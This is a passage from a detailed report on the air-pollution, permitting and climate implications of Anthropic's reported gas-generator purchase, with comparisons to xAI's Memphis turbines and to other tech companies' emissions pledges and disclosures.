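| PM2.5 | 570 | 570 |

For engines without catalysts, the first three figures assume emissions at the federal limits. The formaldehyde figure comes from EPA's 2000 handbook because the agency's limit on organic compounds excludes formaldehyde. The PM2.5 figure comes from the same handbook. SCR mainly removes NOx. The other reductions come from a separate oxidation catalyst, which I assume removes 93% of the carbon monoxide, 90% of the formaldehyde and half of the other organic compounds.

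The 20,000 tonnes is closer to a legal maximum than a forecast. Manufacturers sell many lean-burn engines tuned to 0.5 grams, which would halve that figure. Other developers also seem to expect strong controls. The Environmental Integrity Project's *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers* estimates that 143 GW of planned plants could emit 160,000 tons of health-harming pollutants a year. At that rate, 1.7 GW would emit about 1,700 tonnes a year. Emissions that low would be hard to achieve if most of the plants lacked SCR.

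Turbines without SCR would emit roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes of NOx at full output, about a third as much as engines at the federal limit.

If the generators ran only as backup, 3% of the time, they would emit just 600 tonnes a year, even without SCR. Backup use has caused little measurable pollution in Virginia, where data centers' generators run mainly for tests and outages. Envirotech Online reports that monitors near them recorded nitrogen dioxide below 35 parts per billion, against a limit of 100.

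### Stack height, distance and the number of sites

For a single stack on flat ground, a standard approximation describes the worst pollution that people downwind would breathe:

highest ground-level concentration is proportional to emission rate ÷ (wind speed × release height²)

The release height is the height of the stack plus the distance the hot exhaust rises above it. Doubling this height cuts the peak concentration to about a quarter. Exhaust from engines rises less than exhaust from a turbine because it leaves in many small streams instead of one large one, and nearby buildings can drag it down toward the ground.

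Taller stacks spread pollution out but don't remove it. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models the health effects of turbines that Elon Musk's companies run in Southaven, Mississippi, just outside Memphis. Its main model estimates 4.4 early deaths a year from particles formed by the turbines' NOx, or 5.4 if the exhaust stayed at ground level.

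The difference is small because these particles form and travel over hours. Only half the estimated deaths occur within about 150 km of the site. Nitrogen dioxide stays much closer to the turbines. In the satellite data, the increase fell halfway to its level farther away within about 4 km. Building a plant 10 km from the nearest homes would therefore spare residents most of the nitrogen dioxide but would barely reduce their exposure to the particles.

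Air pollution from power plants commonly harms people far away. Qiang and colleagues cite research finding that about 70% of early deaths from American power plants' PM2.5 and ozone occur outside the state where the pollution was emitted. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Virginia's backup diesel generators cause $220 million to $300 million of health costs, mostly far from the generators. The blogger Masley considers this estimate implausible beside the $1.2 billion in tax revenue that northern Virginia's two main data center counties collect each year, but tax revenue doesn't measure how pollution spreads.

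If Anthropic split the fleet equally between four similar sites, the peak concentration at each would be about a quarter as high, but four places would have polluted air instead of one. Total harm from particles would barely change unless some sites were more remote. Day and Chediak describe a remote area of scrubland and oil derricks in Texas, where two planned gas plants about 30 miles apart could generate more than 10 GW.

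Pollution from separate sites can also overlap. *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes how an Oregon newsroom modelled the combined pollution from a cluster of large data centers, which state regulators had not done.

### Which permits the generators would need

Regulators usually classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is what it would release if every machine ran all year, or for as many hours as its permit allows. A 4.25 MW engine running all year at the federal NOx limit would emit 55 short tons of NOx, or 3.9 with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Anthropic may have bought about 400 engines, and the table shows how few it takes to reach the main federal thresholds.

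| NOx threshold, short tons a year | What it triggers | Engines without SCR | Engines with SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Full construction review where the air meets federal standards | 5 | 65 |
| 100 | Federal operating permit | 2 | 26 |
| 50 | Stricter construction review in "serious" ozone areas | 1 | 13 |
| 25 | Stricter construction review in "severe" ozone areas | 1 | 7 |

Even with SCR, the whole fleet could emit about 1,500 short tons if installed at one site, so it would need a full construction review anywhere in the country. Where the air meets the federal ozone standard, the developer must install the best available control technology, which for a large new engine plant usually means SCR. Where ozone exceeds the standard, the developer must match the lowest emission rate achieved by any plant of that kind and pay other polluters to cut more than the new plant adds.

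Splitting the fleet could weaken these requirements. If the engines had SCR and were divided between seven sites, each site could stay below 250 tons and avoid full construction review where the air meets the standards. However, the developer would have to accept enforceable limits based on SCR, so it couldn't use this route to avoid installing it.

Formaldehyde has its own threshold of 10 tons a year, which two large engines without catalysts would exceed. Federal rules require large new lean-burn engines at a site above that threshold to cut carbon monoxide by 93% or meet a formaldehyde limit, which in practice means installing an oxidation catalyst.

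Texas, one possible location, offers a standard permit for power plants that is quicker to get than an individual one. The 2007 version limits engines that run regularly in the eastern half of the state to 0.14 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, which requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR). In West Texas, engines of up to 10 MW may emit 3.11 pounds, 22 times as much. But a developer can't use the standard permit for a plant large enough to need full federal construction review, and a plant emitting 3.11 pounds per megawatt-hour reaches that threshold at only about 18 MW.

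The rules are stricter around Houston, Dallas–Fort Worth and San Antonio, which all fail the 2015 federal ozone standard. In 2024 the EPA classified all three areas as "serious" under that standard.

The most important recent federal changes concern turbines. In January 2026 the EPA set new limits that let eligible temporary turbines emit up to 25 parts per million of NOx for as long as 24 months, a level they can meet without SCR. Qiang and colleagues note that the agency did not put a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting NOx. Its strictest new limit for gas, 5 parts per million in EPA's *Table 1 to Subpart KKKKa of Part 60*, applies only to heavily used turbines much larger than any Caterpillar sells. In September 2025 the agency said it would let developers start building the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have an air permit. That could help Anthropic open a site sooner,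 but wouldn't relax the limits on its engines.

### What happened in Memphis

Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened Colossus 1 in 2024 and powered it partly with portable turbines. Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Musk that at least 16 were there by June 2024. In early 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 during flyovers. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, which Floodlight's *A different set of rules* says contradicted longstanding EPA policy. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines that required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), over residents' objections. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reports that residents had protested for more than a year.

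The company repeated the approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis but is powered by temporary turbines across the state line in Southaven. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the company said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines, and the state counted 69 by July. Those 69 turbines could produce about 1.8 GW, slightly more than the generators Anthropic bought, and only 14 of them had SCR.

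Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported in July that 59 turbines had no federal air permits. Reuters calculated from manufacturers' data that 30 of them, at 80% load, could emit almost 2,500 short tons of NOx a year, along with 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* noted that these are potential emissions, not measurements.

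Two teams have since studied the pollution with a satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide hourly during daylight. Qiang and colleagues compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines had increased by about half relative to the surrounding area. Data from another satellite showed that this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it shifted with the wind. About 116,000 people live where pollution rose most. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that had recently been active was 25 km away.

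Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines emit 216 kg of NOx an hour, or about 1,900 tonnes a year, based on the turbine models, stack tests and operating data. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, instead calculated 870 kg an hour, or about 7,600 tonnes a year, from the satellite images. That is 19 times what they expected from the permit for the site's planned permanent turbines.

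Neither estimate is clearly better. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their initial results by 1.78 because their method gave readings that were too low at seven other power plants. Even without this correction, their estimate of 489 kg would be more than twice the lower one. Qiang and colleagues' estimate is consistent with the amount of gas that pipelines were scheduled to deliver, as long as the turbines run as cleanly as similar ones did in stack tests. If the turbines run much dirtier, the higher estimate could be right, and the same health model would give about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4. Hourly emissions data could settle the question, but the company doesn't publish them.

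Evidence from Colossus 1 is also mixed. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked the site to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of Memphis. But computer modelling of the company's reported emissions suggested that nitrogen dioxide would stay well within national standards and that PM2.5 would rise by only about 1%, though from a level already above the national limit.

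### The lawsuit and Anthropic's payments

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Southaven turbines in April. Its complaint alleged that at least 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. The alleged emissions rose as the fleet grew and had passed 5,000 tons by the time Tom's Hardware published *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. In June the Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten national security.

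On 30 October Judge Debra Brown let the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's Mississippi gas turbines proceed. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", even though each sat on a trailer. She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI they were exempt, but said the state's view didn't bind the court. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. An agreement with the state lets some turbines stay into 2027.

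Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to Scientific American, and the total could exceed $40 billion by May 2029. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 chips, so Anthropic must be using roughly 100,000 or more at Colossus 2, which has an estimated 440,000 to 770,000. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, it uses perhaps a seventh to a quarter of the chips that the Southaven turbines power. Anthropic doesn't own the turbines, but its payments make running them more profitable.

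### What carries over to Anthropic's engines

The Memphis case shows that a company can run a gas fleet as large as Anthropic's for months before regulators or courts settle which permits it needs. Anthropic could try something similar with portable engines. Federal rules have long treated portable piston engines as mobile equipment if they stay in one place for less than 12 months. Replacements doing the same job count toward that limit, so a plant that powers a data center for years would not qualify. Brown's ruling isn't binding elsewhere, but it makes relying on trailers riskier.

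Southaven's emission rates don't apply to Anthropic's engines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that Southaven's turbines emit 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour without SCR, whereas engines at the federal limit would emit 1.34 kg. With SCR, the figures are about 0.04 kg for turbines and 0.09 kg for engines. The power plants that respond to extra demand on Southaven's regional grid emit 0.18 kg. Anthropic's engines could therefore emit half as much NOx per megawatt-hour as those plants if they have SCR, or seven times as much if they don't. Engines also emit more formaldehyde than turbines, probably several times as much even with an oxidation catalyst.

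The health effects depend on the site, so estimates for Southaven can only illustrate the scale. Qiang and colleagues' main estimate works out to 2.3 early deaths per 1,000 tonnes of NOx. At that rate, engines running at an 80% capacity factor would cause about 37 deaths a year without SCR and between two and three with it. Using a newer estimate of the risk of death from particles would roughly double both figures. The number of deaths could be much lower at a remote site. These figures exclude deaths from ozone, nitrogen dioxide itself and the PM2.5 that engines emit directly.

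The case for SCR is strong near populated areas. In Southaven, each tonne of NOx does about $26,000 of damage, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that removing a tonne from new turbines costs $13,100 to $14,300 over 30 years. Removing a tonne from engines at the federal limit would probably cost less, because they produce more NOx for the same electricity. SCR lets a little unreacted ammonia escape and form particles, but for new turbines at Southaven the benefits still exceed the costs.

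The benefits of fitting selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to a new turbine take nine or ten years to cover its cost, so a regulator who considers only a one-year stay will see little reason to require it. Anthropic owns its generators and could use them much longer. It probably has not installed most of them yet, and fitting SCR to a new turbine takes about 20% less capital than adding it later, so the company has good reason to decide early.

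Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) describes a study that estimated tens of millions of dollars in health damages from the 41 permanent turbines planned for Southaven, even though all of them will have SCR. The center has a stake in the result because it represents the NAACP in the lawsuit, but some harm is likely to continue because SCR does not remove PM2.5.

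### What Climate Power's tracker measures

Climate Power based its claim about Anthropic and Musk on its Data Center Air Pollution Tracker. According to Trellis' *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions*, the tracker in July used Cleanview's list of planned and operating data centers to score eight companies out of 100, with higher scores for cleaner companies. Half of each score depended on how many of a company's projects used or planned to use on-site gas, and half on the carbon intensity of the local grids.

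Despite its name, the July tracker didn't measure NOx, PM2.5 or people's exposure to them. According to Trellis, it counted gas projects whether or not they used SCR, and carbon intensity is a poor guide to local air pollution. A company with a few very large gas plants could also score better than one with many small ones.

On 24 July Anthropic scored 59, close to Google and Meta at 61, while xAI scored 6. The purchase alone couldn't have put Anthropic behind xAI under that method, because losing all 50 points available for avoiding on-site gas would still have left Anthropic with 9. Climate Power must therefore have changed its method, received very different data or based its November claim on something else, such as total pollution, which the phrase "bigger air pollution footprint" suggests.

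The ranking probably doesn't include the OnePWR generators as a separate project, because Cleanview's list is organized by site and the generators have no known site. It could still include some of them indirectly if Anthropic plans to install them at a data center already on the list. The president of Climate Power also described the purchase as adding to pollution that already exceeded Musk's.

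The companies' totals also depend on how the tracker treats the chips Anthropic rents in Memphis. If Climate Power assigned some of the pollution from powering them to Anthropic instead of SpaceX, Anthropic's total would rise and SpaceX's would fall, but air quality would be the same. If it assigned the same pollution to both, adding up the companies' totals would count it twice. Trellis gives no rule for rented capacity, and Climate Power's statement mentions the Memphis payments separately from the ranking.

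Whether Anthropic's engines would actually emit more NOx than SpaceX's Southaven turbines would depend heavily on SCR and timing. With SCR, the engines would emit about 1,100 tonnes a year at an 80% capacity factor, less than the lower estimate for Southaven's temporary turbines. Without it, they could emit 16,000 tonnes, twice the higher estimate. But SpaceX is due to replace the temporary turbines with a permanent plant, whose permit limits it to about 360 tonnes a year. If that happens before Anthropic's whole fleet is running, the engines could emit more NOx than the Southaven plant even with SCR.

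## How the purchase fits Anthropic's climate statements

Buying the generators doesn't break any specific promise that Anthropic is known to have made about gas. The purchase is hardest to reconcile with a goal from 2024, when the company said it offset all its emissions. Its later promises cover other people's electricity bills and an unspecified amount of carbon removal, but not how much gas it will burn or for how long. Most complaints about Anthropic's climate record concern promises it never made rather than promises it broke.

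### The 2024 goal of offsetting all emissions

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 with a model card, a technical document describing the model. In it, the company wrote that it offset its emissions, including those from the cloud computing it used. Outside experts helped measure its footprint each year, and Anthropic then bought enough carbon credits to cover it. The stated goal was a net-zero climate impact every year. Each credit represents a tonne of CO2 that somebody else has avoided emitting or has removed from the air.

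Anthropic later stopped advertising this goal. It mentioned the yearly footprint analysis in the corresponding document for Claude 4 in May 2025, but not the credits or net zero. Raimonde and Maxwell reported in August 2026 that the company had made no net-zero pledge, so Anthropic probably no longer presents the 2024 goal as a pledge.

If the goal still applies, buying gas generators doesn't break it. Anthropic could run them and still call itself net zero, as long as it bought enough carbon credits to cover their emissions. Engines used as a full data center's main power supply would emit 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Covering that with ordinary credits at $10 each would cost $54 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

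Many cheap carbon credits achieve little. Benedict Probst and colleagues estimated in 2024 that less than 16% of the credits from the projects they reviewed represented real cuts in emissions. If Anthropic has dropped the goal without telling anyone, the fair criticism is that it didn't disclose the change, and that criticism would apply even if it hadn't bought the generators.

### What Anthropic asked the government for

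Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center to train a single model in 2027. The generators it has now bought would supply about two thirds of that 2 GW if they ran at 80% of full output.

Anthropic suggested exempting some projects from federal environmental review to speed up permits for gas and other power plants. It also wanted federal loans and strategic reserves to ease shortages of turbines and grid equipment. Anthropic noted that building some generation behind the meter could help data centers open earlier at partial capacity, which comes close to describing the OnePWR deal.

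The paper's targets for new gas power were also requests to the government, and they didn't commit Anthropic to anything. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, nonetheless describes one of them as a promise, quoting the target to begin "preconstruction design work for natural gas plants" by the end of 2026.

The purchase fits the paper well.

### The pledge on electricity bills

In February 2026 Anthropic made its most detailed promises about energy. They concern money more than emissions. Anthropic pledged to:

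- pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers
- work to bring "net-new" power generation online to match their electricity needs
- estimate and cover the effect of its demand on electricity prices wherever that new generation isn't running yet
- invest in systems that cut its data centers' power use when demand on the grid peaks
- be a responsible neighbor, which includes "addressing environmental impacts"

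These promises apply directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases, as in Memphis, the company said only that it was exploring further steps.

The OnePWR generators fit Anthropic's promise of new power. ARY News' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* reports that Anthropic meant to add generation instead of buying credits or contracting for existing capacity. The company set no condition about fuel, so a gas plant meets that description as well as a solar farm does.

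Another buyer would probably have taken these generators, so they aren't entirely new supply. But Anthropic promised to match its own data centers' needs, and it can do that with machines that someone else ordered.

The pledge covers only electricity, so it wouldn't help households with their heating bills if Anthropic's demand raised gas prices. The promise about grid upgrades doesn't matter while a site is off the grid, but it would matter if Anthropic later connected it.

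The promise to address environmental impacts is the one Anthropic could still break with these machines. Its only example was water-efficient cooling, and it is too vague to require any particular pollution control. But running hundreds of engines near homes without selective catalytic reduction would be very hard to reconcile with it.

When he announced the pledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told NBC News that responsible AI development can't stop at the technology and "has to extend to the infrastructure behind it." He was talking about electricity bills, and said the costs of powering Anthropic's models should fall on Anthropic. Climate damage is also a cost of powering them. The earlier estimate for engines, using the EPA's values, was about $1.5 billion a year, and other people will bear nearly all of it. Amodei didn't promise to pay for climate damage, but he would need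 a reason to treat it differently from a higher electricity bill.

### Joining Frontier

Anthropic joined Frontier in June 2026. Frontier's members pool money to buy carbon removal from young companies, which take CO2 out of the air and store it for centuries or longer. The group announced $915 million in new commitments at the same time (Johnson, 2026, *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge*). This is the group's total, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will spend.

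Joining a buyers' group doesn't commit a company to limit its emissions. The purchase therefore doesn't break any promise to Frontier, though it greatly increases the CO2 Anthropic would have to remove to cancel out its emissions.

Frontier's published contracts give an idea of the price of carbon removal. In 2025 its buyers agreed to pay Planetary, which makes seawater less acidic so that it absorbs more CO2, $31.3 million to remove about 115,000 tonnes, or roughly $270 a tonne. They also agreed to pay Arbor, which generates power from waste wood and stores the CO2 underground, $41 million for 116,000 tonnes, or about $350 a tonne. Frontier hopes removal will eventually cost less than $100 a tonne.

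The table applies these prices to a year of emissions from the generators, assuming they are engines.

| Emissions removed each year | At $100 a tonne | At $270 a tonne | At $350 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, CO2 only: 0.2 million tonnes | $20 million | $54 million | $70 million |
| Main supply, CO2 only: 5.4 million tonnes | $540 million | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Main supply with methane, over 100 years: 8.3 million tonnes | $830 million | $2.2 billion | $2.9 billion |

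If the generators are the main supply, removing just their CO2 at 2025 prices would cost $120 to $160 per megawatt-hour generated, compared with about $95 for the electricity itself. Even if Anthropic had contributed the whole $915 million, it would pay to remove only six to eight months of the generators' CO2.

Anthropic could probably afford the cost, since even $1.9 billion is only about six weeks of the rent it pays SpaceX. Finding enough carbon removal to buy would be harder. Together, the Planetary and Arbor contracts cover about 231,000 tonnes over several years, and the generators would emit that much in 16 days.

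Avoiding the emissions would also be much cheaper than removing them. By Baranko's 2024 figures, avoiding a tonne with solar panels and batteries would cost $57, while removing one costs five or six times as much. OraCore, a technology news site, also says companies should both cut emissions and remove carbon, but cut emissions first.

Frontier's founders wanted to create a market that would bring down the price of carbon removal, and a company can help by buying a small amount. This is a good reason for Anthropic to be a member, but a small purchase wouldn't offset emissions of several million tonnes a year.

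### Choosing gas openly

By mid-October Anthropic had published commitments to communities near its data centers. Joshi quotes Anthropic as saying that much of the new power would come from natural gas, which "can be brought online quickly" and is abundant in the places the company was considering. Anthropic also said it was considering renewable energy and would invest in carbon removal to "help address emissions."

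Joshi is hostile to Anthropic and gets some details of the OnePWR deal wrong, such as calling OnePWR a turbine manufacturer. But he is quoting Anthropic's own page, and the purchase plainly fits it. Anthropic had agreed to the deal a few weeks earlier, so the page described a choice it had already made.

The promise to invest in carbon removal has no amount, date or share of emissions, so Anthropic could keep it by removing 1,000 tonnes. The statement about renewable energy is weaker, because considering something isn't a promise to do it. Anthropic has at least hired people who know how to buy clean power. OraCore names one who spent six years on clean energy strategy for Google's data centers and another who worked on energy, including renewables, for Meta's data centers.

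Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. Heatmap News counted 14 uses of the word "energy" and four mentions of climate in the section on business risks. Most of what Anthropic wrote there concerns harm to the company itself. In a line Joshi quotes, Anthropic warned that the "physical effects of climate change may increase our operating costs over time."

Joshi finds this ironic in a company that plans to burn so much gas. He also exaggerates when he says that Anthropic dismissed renewables as too expensive. The company warned only that clean energy might be scarce, late or more expensive. That warning didn't commit Anthropic to buying clean power, so the purchase is consistent with it.

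Anthropic also told investors that it "may face increased scrutiny" on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, including from investors and local communities. The day before the shares began trading, *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company's ESG risks.

Some companies have promised much more before going public. According to Raimonde and Maxwell, the ride-hailing company Lyft bought offsets and committed to carbon neutrality and 100% renewable energy before its 2019 listing. SpaceX, which went public earlier in 2026, did not address emissions in its filing, and that doesn't seem to have hurt its share sale.

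Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to demand more on climate. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's S-1, so the founders can defeat any climate resolution even if every other shareholder supports it. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management, a sustainable investment firm, told Raimonde and Maxwell that about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders had recently voted for better climate disclosure.

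The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, has more influence because it could choose directors who want climate targets. However, the S-1 describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, not climate.

### Whether Anthropic has reported its emissions

By mid-November, Anthropic had not published an emissions total. It says it has measured its footprint since at least 2024, so it presumably had figures it chose not to release.

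California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, should change that. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reported on 16 November that about 2,500 companies had been due to file their first reports the previous week. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to be covered, and neither had published a carbon report before the deadline. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic filed on time. Joshi wrote just after the deadline that the company had never disclosed emissions data, but a new filing might not have been public by then.

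The first report covers the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025), so generators that started running in 2027 would first appear in a report due in 2028.

A company's classification of its emissions determines what it has to report. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used emissions accounting standard, Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from its supply chain and the use of its products. For an AI company, Scope 3 includes emissions from making the chips it uses.

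On 9 November, just before the deadline, a federal appeals court let California require Scope 1 and 2 reports but blocked the Scope 3 reports due in 2027. Mirza (2026) reports in *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision* that the court also halted SB 261, a companion law on the financial risks companies face from climate change. California could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

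The ruling makes the classification of rented data centers much more important. If Anthropic counted them as Scope 3, it would previously have been able to delay reporting their emissions by a year. Now it may never have to report them, at least in California. European rules could require a full account by 2029, but the European Union has already delayed and narrowed those rules.

| Who runs the power supply | Likely scope for Anthropic | Must California reports include it? |
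|---|---|---|
| Anthropic owns and runs the generators | 1 | Yes |
| Anthropic owns them, but a contractor controls how they run | 1, or possibly 2 or 3 | Depends on the accounting method |
| Another company owns them and sells Anthropic the power | 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic rents computing in another company's data center | 2 or 3 | Not if it is Scope 3 |

The second row is uncertain because the protocol offers several ways to decide which emissions count as a company's own. The company can count emissions in proportion to its ownership share, or count those from operations it controls, either financially or day to day. If Anthropic used the day-to-day test and gave a contractor full authority over the plant, it could argue that the emissions were the contractor's.

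EconoTimes reports that Anthropic will pay for fuel at some gas-powered sites. That doesn't establish whether Anthropic will own or run the plants, because a customer can supply gas to a plant that another company owns and runs.

Scope 1 figures are harder to reduce on paper than Scope 2 figures. If Anthropic had bought the power from OnePWR for its own data center, the emissions would have been Scope 2, which companies calculate in two ways. One uses the emissions from power plants in the area. The other counts contracts, so a company can buy certificates from a wind farm elsewhere and report much lower emissions. The protocol requires both figures, but companies tend to advertise the lower one. If Anthropic burns the gas itself, it has to report the CO2 under Scope 1, where certificates can't reduce the figure.

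A Scope 1 figure would still leave out some of the warming. If the engines were used as the main supply, they would account for 8.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. About 6.9 million tonnes would come from the exhaust and count as Scope 1. The other 1.4 million would come from leaking wells and pipelines and count as Scope 3.

### How other companies compare

Google, Microsoft and Meta set ambitious climate goals around 2020, before data centers needed nearly as much power as they do now. All three are turning to new gas plants despite those goals.

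| Company | Publishes its emissions | Climate goal | Example of gas use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No total by mid-November | Offset everything each year (2024), apparently dropped | 1.7 GW of its own generators |
| OpenAI | No, as of August | None, as of August | At least 2.1 GW of engines at a Texas site |
| Google | Yes | Net zero by 2030 | Plant in Illinois with planned carbon capture |
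| Microsoft | Yes | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Two plants in Wisconsin |
| Meta | Yes | Net zero by 2030 | Three plants in Louisiana |

The larger companies usually pair gas with some clean power. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft is investing in solar elsewhere in Wisconsin to offset its two gas plants, and that Meta is doing something similar for its Louisiana data center. Solar power elsewhere reduces emissions if it replaces coal or gas on another part of the grid, but it doesn't reduce the air pollution that people near the gas plant breathe.

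Anthropic has not announced any clean power to go with the OnePWR generators, which is the most important difference between its approach and theirs. Anthropic is less unusual among developers of on-site power. Better Data Center Project estimates that even by 2032, renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from the dedicated power projects that data center developers have proposed.

OpenAI is the closest match to Anthropic, as it also had no climate goal in August. OpenAI's commitments to communities mention saving water and protecting local ecosystems. Anthropic has gone slightly further by joining Frontier, though Google's parent company and Meta helped found that group in 2022.

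Setting a climate target doesn't guarantee lower emissions. Google aimed to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but they rose 54% in the first five years, even though carbon-free sources supplied about two thirds of the energy its buildings used in 2024. Google is much closer to breaking a major climate promise than Anthropic is, but outsiders know this only because Google set a target and published the figures. Comparing companies only by their broken promises would favor Anthropic because it has made so few.
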